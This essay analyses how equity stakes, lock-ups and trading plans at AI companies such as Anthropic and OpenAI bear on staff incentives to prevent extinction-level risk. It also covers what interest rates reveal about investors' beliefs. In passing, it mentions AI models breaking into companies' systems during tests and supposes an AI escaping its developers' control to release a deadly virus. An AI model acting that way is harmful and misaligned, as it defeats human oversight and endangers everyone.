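# Why personal equity stakes matter little for extinction-level AI risk

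## How AI company staff hold and sell their shares

Companies that develop advanced AI pay their staff partly in shares. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, the shares have risen in value so fast that many employees' holdings are worth far more than they could have saved from their salaries. These employees also decide, day to day, how carefully the companies build and test their systems. If they expect to sell soon, they may care less about harm that would come after the sale. That worry applies less to human extinction, which would kill former shareholders too, than to the ruin of one company, which they could survive with their money intact.

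An equity stake is the shares, or rights to obtain shares, that a person holds in the company they work for. One person's case illustrates the several rules that determine when a holder can turn a stake into money.

### One employee, from grant to sale

A hypothetical engineer joined Anthropic in the autumn of 2022, when the company was less than two years old. Along with her salary, she received options to buy 10,000 shares later at a fixed price of 52 cents each, the average for options Anthropic granted up to 2023. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it charged $83 a share. Mediafax (2026), a Romanian news agency, estimated the gain on 10,000 such options at that price to be about $825,000 before taxes and other costs.

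Her options vested, meaning that they became hers gradually, over a period that American start-ups commonly set at four years. On that schedule she owned half of them by the autumn of 2024 and all of them by the autumn of 2026. If she had resigned halfway through, she would have lost the other half. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026), Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, told CNN that the cost of leaving had clearly kept people at Anthropic.

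Staff can't readily turn vested options into cash, because a private company's shares don't trade on a stock exchange. They mostly wait for a tender offer, an organised chance for shareholders to sell some of their shares. Anthropic held one in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, current and former staff with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, up to a limit of $2 million each. Anthropic bought the shares itself, at a price that valued the company at $61.5 billion. The engineer qualified, but suppose she kept all her shares and waited for the listing.

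### Anthropic's listing and the sale schedule

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft registration to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. It priced its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, on November 18, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. *Anthropic IPO* (Bercea, 2026) summarises the final prospectus, which offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.34 billion in all. At that price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting the shares that options and similar promises will create.

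The engineer could not sell all their shares as soon as the company listed, because of a lock-up. This is a period after a stock market listing when insiders are barred from selling some or all of their shares. It is meant to prevent a rush of sales that would push the price down, as the Indian newspaper Financial Express explains. Lock-ups usually last three to six months. Anthropic staggered its lock-up, letting staff sell a small part of their shares immediately and restricting its seven co-founders for longer.

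| When | Staff other than founders | The seven co-founders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the offering itself | No sales | 23.65 million shares |
| First trading day, November 19, 2026 | Up to 10% of holdings | No further sales |
| After the annual results for 2026, early in 2027 | Up to another 35% | No further sales |
| After the first-quarter 2027 results, or by May 17, 2027 | Lock-up ends; sales through prearranged plans | Up to 29% of the holdings under lock-up |
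| After the third-quarter 2027 results, or by November 18, 2027 | No lock-up left | Lock-up ends |

The founders' lock-up, usually reported in the press as 365 days, is therefore looser than it sounds. They sold nearly $2 billion of shares at the offer price before it took effect, and they can sell more than a quarter of the rest after about six months. Most of their wealth does stay tied to the company for up to a year. They also keep control of it. Bercea notes that a company they own holds 50.1% of the votes, although a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board.

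On the first day the engineer could sell 1,000 shares. The price opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, so selling them all at the close would have brought her about $97,000 before tax. She can sell another 3,500 after the annual results. The public held only about 6% of the company's shares, and Gulf News (2026) reported that the price fell as much as 10% before the market opened on the second day, amid fear of insider selling. It is unknown how many employees sold on the first day.

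Her last 5,500 shares are subject to a rule that ordinary staff rarely face. Anthropic requires most employees to sell through a prearranged trading plan, called a 10b5-1 plan after the relevant SEC rule. According to the Indian business newspaper Mint, the employee commits in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date. SEC rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is extending the wait to 60 days for many employees. Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser with clients at Anthropic, told Business Insider that employees can set up a plan only in a five-day window around each quarterly report.

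At most listed companies, staff can trade as they like for some weeks after each set of results. Compulsory trading plans are unusual even for senior staff. 董's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, cites the law firm Gibson Dunn's finding that only 13% of S&P 100 companies require or encourage directors and executives to trade solely through such plans. Anthropic had two reasons to require them for all employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, speaks at length to the whole staff twice a month, and the more employees know, the greater the risk that one of them trades on inside information. Plans also spread sales over time, which steadies the share price.

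Those plans also matter for safety. Suppose the engineer learns that a new model has a dangerous fault. Insider-trading law forbids her to sell on that knowledge, and the waiting period makes a quick sale impractical. But a plan she made months earlier would keep selling her shares on the dates she set.

A person's financial horizon is the time until their wealth stops depending on the company's share price. If the engineer sells at every opportunity and makes her plan around the first-quarter results in the spring of 2027, she could be out by that summer, some eight months after the listing. A colleague who joined in 2025 on the same four-year vesting schedule would not own all of his shares until 2029, regardless of the lock-up. Such cases are common. On September 30, 2026, holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested and about $46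 billion had not.

### How much the staff stand to gain

The same first-day selling limit of 10% applied to the engineer and to Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, but they stand to gain very different amounts. The engineer has 10,000 options. Rao received 14 million in 2024 at $1.30 each, and IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports a Reuters estimate that they carry a gross gain of roughly $1 billion.

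Estimates of the whole workforce's holdings conflict. CNBC used share counts in Anthropic's filings to put the employees' combined stake at about $232 billion at the offer price, an average of some $44 million across about 5,300 workers. Individual holdings vary widely. Hill estimates that about 5,100 employees, 96% of the staff, hold equity worth more than $1 million, as many as 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and about 600 hold more than $100 million. The research firm Sacra's estimate is much lower, at roughly 2,800 current and former employees with at least $1 million.

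Both firms estimated holdings with models, since Anthropic does not publish what each employee holds. Much of the gap between their figures probably comes from what they counted. Sacra included only vested equity and assumed a company value of $1.35 trillion, somewhat below the value at listing. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its September 2026 employees had been there for 21 months or less. On a four-year schedule, less than half of their original grants would have vested. Sacra's figures look closer to what staff already owned, while Hill's look closer to what they may eventually own. Neither set of figures measures cash received, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* points out about Hill's.

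Some of this wealth will go to charity instead of to the employees, and Anthropic matches the shares its staff pledge. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, people hired before May 17, 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three for every one. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, matched one for one. A pledge reduces what the employee personally gains from a high share price, but does not affect when they can sell the rest.

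### OpenAI's tender offers

OpenAI remains private, so its staff have no comparable calendar and depend on the company's tender offers. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) reports that these have come about once a year and have grown. Staff sold $1.5 billion of shares in November 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion, and $6.6 billion in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion. In August 2026, current and former employees sold about $7 billion more, at a valuation of $852 billion. Outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank bought the shares in the earlier rounds, but OpenAI itself bought them in 2026.

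*AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had together cashed out $14 billion even before the August sale. So even if a listing is far off, staff may have a short financial horizon, at least for the shares the company lets them sell.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 without naming a date. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public that year, citing the work still needed on safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). At a conference in early November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was asked whether the company would be ready in 2027 and answered "I think so. Yes" (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*). His answer did not commit OpenAI to listing that year,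 and the company has been raising private money partly in case the listing is delayed (TechCentral.ie, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) covered the latest such round two days after Brockman spoke.

### The worry about early sales

Short-termism means giving up larger later value for smaller gains that arrive before one sells or leaves. For example, suppose that early in 2027 the engineer can propose safety tests that would delay a product and lower the share price by 1%. The tests would also remove a 10% chance of a lawsuit in 2029 that would halve the company's value, an expected loss of 5%. If she will still own her shares in 2029, the tests are worth it to her even on purely selfish grounds. If she will have sold by the summer of 2027, she takes the 1% loss without benefiting from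 the lower lawsuit risk, unless buyers can see that the company has done the tests and pay more for her shares as a result.

Anthropic's sale schedule makes such reasoning possible for some of its staff. This is not evidence that anyone there reasons this way, and people have many motives for careful work besides the price of their shares. The calculation also assumes that the harm is a lawsuit that affects one company and leaves the engineer free to enjoy the money she has already taken out.

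A company-level disaster is a liability, scandal or collapse that destroys much of one company's value while the wider economy goes on. In tests during 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real companies. If a later break-in shut down a hospital chain and courts made the developer pay for the resulting deaths, the developer's shares might lose most of their value while wages, banks and house prices elsewhere stayed much the same.

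An extinction-level catastrophe kills everyone, or leaves everyone so poor that their earlier wealth doesn't help them. An example would be an AI system that escaped its developers' control and released a virus that nobody survived. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic disclosed to investors both a risk to humanity and its dependence on two customers for nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*.

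## The argument that selling shares changes nothing in an extinction

Suppose the safety tests that the engineer could propose early in 2027 guarded against a virus that kills everyone, rather than against a lawsuit. They would still lower the share price by 1%, costing her about $8,000 at the offer price, but they would also cut the chance that everyone dies in 2029 by one percentage point. Her plan to sell by the summer of 2027 now makes almost no difference to whether she should want the tests, because selling her shares would pass the risk of a lawsuit to the buyer but not the risk of dying. If the virus came in 2029, it would kill her just as it would kill a colleague who had kept every share, and the money from the sale wouldn't protect her.

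### Four premises

The general claim is that in an extinction-level catastrophe, people who sold their shares end up no better off than people who kept them. It rests on four premises:

1. In the catastrophe, no form of wealth helps its owner.
2. Sellers do not spend the proceeds before the catastrophe.
3. The timing of sales does not alter the chance of catastrophe.
4. The choice is between keeping shares and selling them, not between owning shares and never having owned any.

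In an extinction-level catastrophe, cash, houses and gold become as useless as shares. But selling shares can help in a disaster that people can survive by paying for protection. For example, if a remote house and a large store of food could keep a family alive through a pandemic, someone who had sold shares in time to buy them would be much better off.

The argument also assumes that the seller's money is still in savings when the catastrophe comes. If the engineer sold 1,000 shares on the first trading day and spent the $97,000 on a year of travel, she would have benefited from the sale even if a catastrophe came later.

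The date of a share sale would not affect the chance of catastrophe through a change in ownership. Every seller needs a buyer, so sales change who owns Anthropic but leave it the same company with the same challenges, as Roberts points out in *The Mighty ANThropic Goes Public*. Sales also don't shift control, because the founders' 50.1% of the votes comes from a single share, which Bercea notes keeps that weight however many other shares Anthropic issues. That share lapses only if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days and a 450-day transition then runs out, or if a supermajority of the founders redeem it. Anthropic warns in its registration statement that its governance may make it hard for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers, according to Jarvis (2026) in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. If every employee sold on the same day, the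 founders would still be in charge. Sales could still affect the risk if people who had sold then did their work less carefully.

This argument covers only the choice between keeping and selling shares, but owning shares at all might make people reckless. A person who would become vastly richer if a new model succeeded might accept more danger to launch it, whether he meant to sell in 2027 or in 2037. Anthropic appears to ask job candidates about this. Fortune (2026) cites a candidate who recalled on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, admitting in the interview process that they would be unhappy if the shares became worthless. Fortune also says that Amodei has reportedly worried about whether the company can keep staff who are committed to its mission when the financial incentives are so large. Both concerns are about how much people stand to gain, so a rule about when they may sell would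 not resolve either.

### The gain from keeping a stake

A hypothetical researcher has $10 million of shares and no other wealth. He can sell today and save the cash, or keep the shares for several years. Humanity goes extinct during that time with probability q. If humanity survives, the company fails with probability f, which makes the shares worthless. If the company survives too, their value is multiplied by g.

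As an illustration, let q = 0.1, f = 0.2 and g = 2. Some people at Anthropic do think the chance of extinction is about 10%. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). He was referring to future systems that can improve themselves, and he considers the risk from current models low. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) calls his number a considered guess and adds that serious researchers put it far lower, some of them near zero.

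| What happens | Probability | Wealth if he keeps | Wealth if he sells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 10% | Nothing he can use | Nothing he can use |
| Humanity survives, the company fails | 18% | $0 | $10 million |
| Humanity survives, the company thrives | 72% | $20 million | $10 million |

If he keeps the shares, his expected payoff is 0.72 × $20 million, or $14.4 million. If he sells, it is 0.9 × $10 million, or $9 million, so keeping is better by $5.4 million. With no risk of extinction, his expected payoff would be $16 million from keeping and $10 million from selling, a difference of $6 million. The 10% risk of extinction therefore reduces the advantage of keeping by a tenth, but keeping is still the better choice.

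The same holds for any values of q, f and g, except that when q = 1 nothing he does with the shares matters. Write S for the value of the stake today and u(x) for how much the researcher values having wealth x. Write d for how he values the outcome in which everyone dies. The expected values of his two options are:

Keep: q·d + (1−q)[(1−f)·u(gS) + f·u(0)]

Sell: q·d + (1−q)·u(S)

The term q·d is the same in both, because he dies either way and his wealth does nothing for him. It drops out when he subtracts one from the other:

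Gain from keeping = (1−q)[(1−f)·u(gS) + f·u(0) − u(S)]

Extinction now appears only in the factor (1−q), which is positive unless extinction is certain. A higher q shrinks the gain or loss from keeping the shares but can't turn a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain. Whether he should keep or sell therefore depends on the square bracket, which contains only the company's prospects and his attitude to money. Decision theorists call this reasoning the sure-thing principle. If an outcome is the same whichever option a person picks, it gives no reason to prefer either.

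The dollar figures apply to a risk-neutral holder, who values each extra dollar equally. Most people value their second $10 million less than their first, which makes selling more attractive. If the company has a 20% chance of failing, a risk-neutral holder should keep his shares if he expects them to grow by a factor of more than 1.25 if it survives. A holder who values wealth by its square root needs a factor of about 1.56, so he would sell at a factor of 1.5, while the risk-neutral holder would keep his shares. Each would make the same choice whether the chance of extinction were zero, 10% or 50%.

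Frightening news about AI often raises the risk to the company as well as the risk of extinction, so a rush by employees to sell after such news would not necessarily count against the argument. Suppose AI models break into more companies' systems, and the researcher raises his estimate of q from 0.1 to 0.2. If he changes nothing else, he should still keep his shares, though his expected gain over selling falls to $4.8 million. If he also expects the break-ins to bring lawsuits and strict new rules, he might raise f from 0.2 to 0.6. Keeping the shares would then give him an expected $8 million if humanity survived, less than the $10 million from selling. He should therefore sell, as he would if he thought extinction impossible.

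Investors can use the same reasoning to compare any two assets. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared Anthropic's shares with its junior debt, which appeared to trade at a yield of about 8.5%. He thought the yield was fair but the debt was a far worse purchase than the shares. He left extinction out of the comparison because, although Anthropic "might also kill everyone", "in that case the stock and the bond perform identically".

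The argument has one small exception, because the factor (1−q) does not reduce what the researcher gives up today, such as the weeks he might spend arranging a sale. If extinction were likely enough, a small financial gain from selling might not justify those weeks. But he would then be choosing between money later and time now, rather than between two ways of holding savings.

### How much keepers and sellers want to prevent extinction

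The risk of extinction does not affect whether the researcher should sell his shares. At his level of wealth, selling them only slightly changes how much he wants to lower that risk.

In an extinction, the researcher would die whether he had kept his shares or sold them. Selling changes only the wealth he would enjoy if humanity survived, which on the original numbers is an expected $16 million if he keeps the shares and $10 million if he sells. Suppose he values being alive, apart from this money, at $100 million. Survival is then worth $116 million to him if he keeps the shares and $110 million if he sells. A safety measure that cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth $1.16 million to him in the first case and $1.10 million in the second, so selling removes about 5% of his selfish reason to want the measure.

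The gap is $60,000 whatever value he puts on his life. If he valued his life at $1 billion, the gap would be about 0.6% of what the measure was worth to him. That percentage would be smaller if he also counted the lives of his family, or of everyone else.

Selling could matter more for the richest holders. Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, has options with a gross gain of roughly $1 billion. Suppose he has the same prospects as the researcher and also values his life at $100 million. Survival would then be worth $1.7 billion to him if he kept his stake and $1.1 billion if he sold it. Selling would remove about a third of his selfish reason to prevent extinction. This surely overstates the effect, because it counts his second billion as worth as much as his first. But for people this rich, the claim that sales hardly matter depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them.

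Selling can also slightly increase the researcher's reason to prevent extinction. If he thought the company had a 60% chance of failing and kept his shares, he would expect only $8 million if humanity survived, against $10 million if he sold. Longer lock-ups are therefore a weak way to make staff care about extinction. On the original numbers, a lock-up would strengthen the researcher's reason to prevent it by about 5%, and it would slightly weaken that reason for staff who were pessimistic about the company.

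### What the warning in Anthropic's prospectus can tell a shareholder

Buyers of Anthropic's shares faced the same puzzle when they read its prospectus. In *There's No Time to Buy Cursor*, Bloomberg's finance columnist Matt Levine (2026) writes that a prospectus normally contains an overview of the business, audited accounts, often a manifesto from the founder, and risk factors. Anthropic's risk factors filled 93 of the 335 pages in the version it filed publicly in late October 2026. The company warned there that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponised it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Reuters noted of an earlier draft that few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their technology could cause human extinction.

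Months before that filing, the securities lawyer Meredith Ervine (2026), in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?*, asked what purpose such a warning could serve. Companies write risk factors to describe what makes an investment risky and to protect themselves against lawsuits. Neither purpose makes much sense if everyone is dead, because no one would be left to invest or sue. Ervine was partly joking, but she also thought it would be strange to leave out the worst risk of all when the companies' chief executives speculate about it in public.

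Levine had already made the point about lawsuits in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* (2025), where he said nobody would pay if AI models wiped out humanity, because there would be no humans left to sue. The business news site Semafor joked about the same problem in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a set of imaginary risk factors. In one, a company invites investors to work out its "terminal value", the standard term for what a business will be worth beyond the years that analysts forecast in detail, and then regrets its choice of words.

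State of AI, a trade publication, argued in September that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial, so a warning of extinction is "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error". Information is material when it would matter to a reasonable investor's decision. If the decision is whether to hold Anthropic's shares or some other asset, the warning is a category error, because the possibility of extinction gives an investor no reason to prefer one to the other. That possibility matters enormously to her as a person who might die, but declining to buy the shares would not protect her.

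#### From extinction to reputational harm

Lawyers can make the danger relevant to shareholders by describing it as harm to the business. In a five-minute search of EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings, Ervine found companies already doing so. They said that some uses of AI might have broad effects on society, which might damage their reputation. She suggested they were telling investors that they could lose money if customers came to believe the company's AI might destroy humanity. State of AI expected Anthropic to do the same, describing catastrophic risk in terms of regulation, reputation and liability.

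Anthropic did this in much of its filing. It warned that its models might develop faster than its safety measures and that this "could adversely affect our business", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also warned that a serious incident with any company's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry. But it included the plain warning about humanity too, so State of AI's prediction was only partly right. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary, and played down the danger considerably.

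The filing's business warnings are the more useful ones for shareholders. An investor who expects a backlash or a costly new law can sell before it comes and leave the loss to someone else. Investors seem to have read the filing this way. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was how misbehaving models would affect Anthropic's ability to grow.

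The word "catastrophic" also gives Anthropic a possible legal defence that "existential" does not. If an AI system killed a million people, the courts would still be open, and shareholders who had lost money could sue Anthropic for hiding the danger. The company could then point to its warning. It might need that defence because it may not be able to insure against such a disaster. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's statement that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

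AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes filling that gap with catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens, and that money goes towards the damage. The proposal also aims to use the bonds to make AI developers adopt tougher safety standards. The payments themselves could help only if the disaster left people alive to receive them.

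#### Lawsuits before a catastrophe

Shareholders could also sue before any catastrophe, and Levine has suggested, as a joke, that this might save humanity. *Musk Mars Merger, Maybe* (Bloomberg, 2026) combines two running themes of his newsletter. One is that when a public company does something bad, someone sues it for securities fraud, because lawyers can present almost any bad act as a deception of shareholders. The other is that some odd feature of the legal or financial system might stop AI from enslaving humanity.

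His example was a complaint to the SEC in which a former Google employee alleged that the company had helped an Israeli military contractor analyse drone video in 2024. Google's published AI principles ruled out weapons work at the time, and the company had included them in its federal filings. The former employee therefore accused Google of misleading investors as well as breaking its own policy.

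Anthropic's filing could expose it to similar claims. In the filing, Anthropic told investors that companies building the most advanced AI must invest in safety and alignment. If it quietly cut that work and its share price fell when the cuts became public, shareholders might argue that it had misled them. They could sue before any extinction occurred, and fear of a lawsuit might lead the company to keep up work that also lowers the risk of extinction. There is no evidence yet that this has happened. The pressure would also come from an ordinary fall in the share price, which the engineer could avoid by selling first.

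An investor who takes the warning about human extinction seriously has a reason to spend more now, since she might not live to use her savings. But the warning gives her no reason to prefer a savings account to Anthropic's shares.

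## Spending before a catastrophe, and what market prices show

The comparison between keeping and selling shares assumed that a seller saves the proceeds. But a seller who spends them before a catastrophe will have benefited from the money.

Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% a year and an employee can't sell her shares for three years. Her chance of surviving all three years is 0.9³, or 72.9%, so there is a 27% chance that she never spends the money. Her shares would have to grow by about 37% over the three years, or 11% a year, to match the expected spending that cash would give her today. This gives her a reason to sell early, which gets stronger as the risk rises.

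This reason is weaker at the levels of risk that people at Anthropic have estimated. Hubinger's estimate was somewhat above 10% over a decade. A 10% risk spread evenly over a decade is about 1% a year, so someone who waits three years has about a 3% chance of never spending the money.

Even at a 10% annual risk, the 27% figure overstates the loss from waiting, because few people would spend everything at once. Suppose the employee has $10 million of shares and would spend $500,000 of it each year if she could sell. A catastrophe at the end of the first year would deprive her of $500,000 of spending, at the end of the second $1 million, and at the end of the third $1.5 million. Weighted by their probabilities (10%, 9% and 8.1%), these losses come to about $260,000, or 2.6% of her stake. She would have died with the rest unspent even if she had been able to sell. She can reduce the loss further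 by spending her other savings first and rebuilding them once she can sell.

Wanting to spend soon makes today's share price matter slightly more to staff, which could make them less careful about safety, but the effect is small. The engineer's safety tests would cost her about $8,000 and cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. If she had planned to save that $8,000 for three years, with a 10% yearly risk of catastrophe, it would be worth only about $5,800 to her in expected spending. If she plans to spend it at once, it is worth the full $8,000, so the tests cost her about $2,200 more. But if she values her life at $10 million, the tests are worth $100,000 to her, far more than they cost her in either case.

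Spending also leaves a person with less to lose. For the researcher who sold his shares and saved the cash, survival was worth $110 million, of which $100 million was for his life and $10 million for the money. If he had spent all the money before the catastrophe, survival would have been worth $100 million, and his selfish reason to prevent extinction would have been only 9% weaker.

### Berezin and Buiter on nuclear war

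In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, an investment strategist and an economist disagreed about whether investors should take the end of civilisation into account. Peter Berezin, chief global strategist at BCA Research, put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within twelve months at 10%, but still advised clients to stay optimistic about shares for the year. From a purely financial perspective, he wrote, investors should "largely ignore existential risk". He argued that nobody could protect a portfolio against such a war, because every other asset would fall along with shares, so investors should hold whatever would rise if the war didn't come.

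MoneyWeek's *Pricing Armageddon* likened this advice to a story that the trader Art Cashin told about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. When Cashin wanted to sell shares, his mentor told him to buy if he heard that missiles were flying, because if the report was true, they would all be dead and the trade would never go through. Berezin also saw a possible profit in buying shares cheaply during a panic, which he expected because Google searches for "nuclear war" had jumped and people were rushing to buy potassium iodide, an anti-radiation treatment.

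The economist Willem Buiter replied in Project Syndicate. He agreed that nobody can hedge against an apocalypse, and that the make-up of a portfolio stops mattering once a missile is on its way. But a share's fair value is the sum of its expected dividends, with later and riskier dividends counting for less, so a 10% chance that the dividends will stop lowers that value today. Buiter thought investors were underestimating both the likelihood of nuclear war and the damage it would do to profits. He called the result an "apocalypse-denial bubble" and argued that if it burst without a war, people who had bet against shares could prove prudent.

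Suppose a share pays $5 a year forever and a government bond pays $105 in a year. If there is no risk of extinction, an investor who discounts future money by 5% a year values both at $100.

| Chance of extinction | Value of the share | Value of the bond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $100 | $100 |
| 10% in the coming year, none after that | $90 | $90 |
| 10% every year | $30 | $90 |

Berezin's estimate covered only the coming year, as in the middle row. Both assets lose a tenth of their value, so the risk gives the investor no reason to swap one for the other, and Berezin was right about that choice. But each asset is now worth only $90 of spending today, so if the investor could still sell either for $100, she should sell some and spend the money. Buiter was right about this choice between saving and spending, and about the fair price that follows from it.

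The bottom row shows when Buiter's bet against shares could work. A danger that recurs every year lowers the share's value far more than the bond's, because most of the share's dividends lie many years ahead. If other investors overlooked the danger and still paid $100 for the share, an investor who saw it could sell, hold short-term bonds, and wait for the price to fall towards $30. She would profit only if the others noticed the danger before the catastrophe.

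An employee can reason in the same way if she believes that investors underrate the risk of extinction and will soon realise it. She has a motive to sell before the share price falls. In the researcher's calculation, this motive would belong under the company's prospects, because the fall would happen while everyone was alive. Moving her money into other companies' shares wouldn't help much, because their distant profits would lose value too.

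### How extinction risk raises interest rates

If many people want to spend before a catastrophe, that should affect interest rates. Suppose someone spends the same amount every year. Even if she were sure to be alive, she would prefer money now to money later at a rate ρ of 1% a year. Let q be the yearly chance of extinction and r the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation.

If she saves a dollar, she gives up a dollar of spending today. Next year she has 1+r dollars, but she is alive to spend them only with probability 1−q, and she values them a little less because they come later. Saving and spending are equally attractive to her when

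1 = (1−q)(1+r) / (1+ρ)

which rearranges to

1+r = (1+ρ) / (1−q)

With no risk of extinction, the interest rate r equals ρ, or 1%. With a 5% yearly risk, 1+r is 1.01/0.95, so r is about 6.3%. At any lower rate, people would rather spend than save, and borrowers competing for scarce savings would bid the rate up.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used this logic to infer investors' beliefs about AI from interest rates. They pointed out that expecting rapid growth raises interest rates, as expecting a catastrophe does, because people who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now. In the simplest model, the Ramsey rule, the interest rate is r = ρ + g/σ, where g is the growth rate of consumption and σ measures how readily people shift spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of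 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues used to define a successful AI transformation, gives 31%.

The link between growth and interest rates depends on several assumptions. If growth becomes more uncertain as well as faster, people may save more as a precaution, pushing rates down. If people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', growth that enriches everyone gives them no reason to save less. The link between extinction and interest rates still holds in both cases. It fails only if neither savers nor investors anticipate the danger.

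#### The evidence on growth and early death

Chow and colleagues tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates by comparing professional forecasters' growth expectations with ten-year rates on inflation-linked bonds. These bonds adjust their payments for inflation, so their rates show real interest rates fairly directly. Where forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher, rates were about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample, where they had to subtract forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields, the difference was only about 0.2 points. Expected growth explained roughly a quarter of the variation in rates at best, and about 1% in the larger sample.

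The evidence on how extinction risk affects saving and investment is indirect. It comes from studies of people who learned that they would live longer or die sooner than they had thought. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another study from Malawi, people invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly gloomy beliefs about their own survival. Among people who carry the gene for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, those who found out earlier were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

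These studies support the claim that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. They are weaker evidence about extinction, which would also kill a person's children and heirs, or about what happens when everyone's outlook changes at once. Cold War surveys on the fear of nuclear war come closer to that case, but Chow and colleagues report both positive and negative correlations between that fear and saving.

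In the forum post that grew into the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Under the formula, low rates are consistent with only a small yearly risk of extinction. The ten-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. With ρ at 1% and no expected growth, that rate is consistent with a yearly extinction risk of about 0.6%, and any expected growth would reduce the figure.

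A risk the size of Hubinger's estimate would be hard to detect this way, though. A 10% chance spread over a decade would raise a 1% interest rate only to about 2.1%, and rates move that much for many other reasons. Low rates are decent evidence that investors don't expect a 5% or 10% chance of extinction each year, but we can't use them to tell whether investors expect a 1% or 10% chance per decade.

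### What bond yields did when new AI models came out

Changes in interest rates around AI news may be more informative than the level of rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined yields on US government bonds around major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. If the releases had made investors expect either extinction or much faster growth, yields should have risen.

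Yields instead fell between six weeks before a release and six weeks after it, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities. To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi measured yield changes around 5,000 sets of random dates. Within 15 trading days either side of a release, random dates produced changes as extreme only about 4% of the time, after a correction for the number of bonds tested. Within 30 trading days, the figure was 13%, which is too high to rule out chance with much confidence.

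They then sorted the releases by whether users of the forecasting website Metaculus moved their median date for the arrival of general AI earlier or later. The date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 with earlier dates. Andrews and Farboodi had already found falling yields in their 2025 version, which covered only releases from 2023 and 2024.

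In a simple model of the economy, a fall of this size means that an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Extreme outcomes include both extinction and a world so rich that money no longer matters. If the change reflected extinction risk, investors would have found the average release slightly reassuring. That would be an odd reaction to evidence of faster progress, and other explanations seem more likely.

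A test by Andrews and Farboodi supports the same conclusion. They compared the price of an ordinary government bond with that of an inflation-protected bond that pays out on the same date. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability can't alter the ratio between their prices. The ratio did change around releases, at least for bonds maturing in about nine years or more, so investors can't have been reacting only to a change in the risk of extinction.

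Several economists have explained how good news about AI could lower yields. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields mean that investors expect less growth. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary of this line of work, AI progress may improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model with differences between households in which the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

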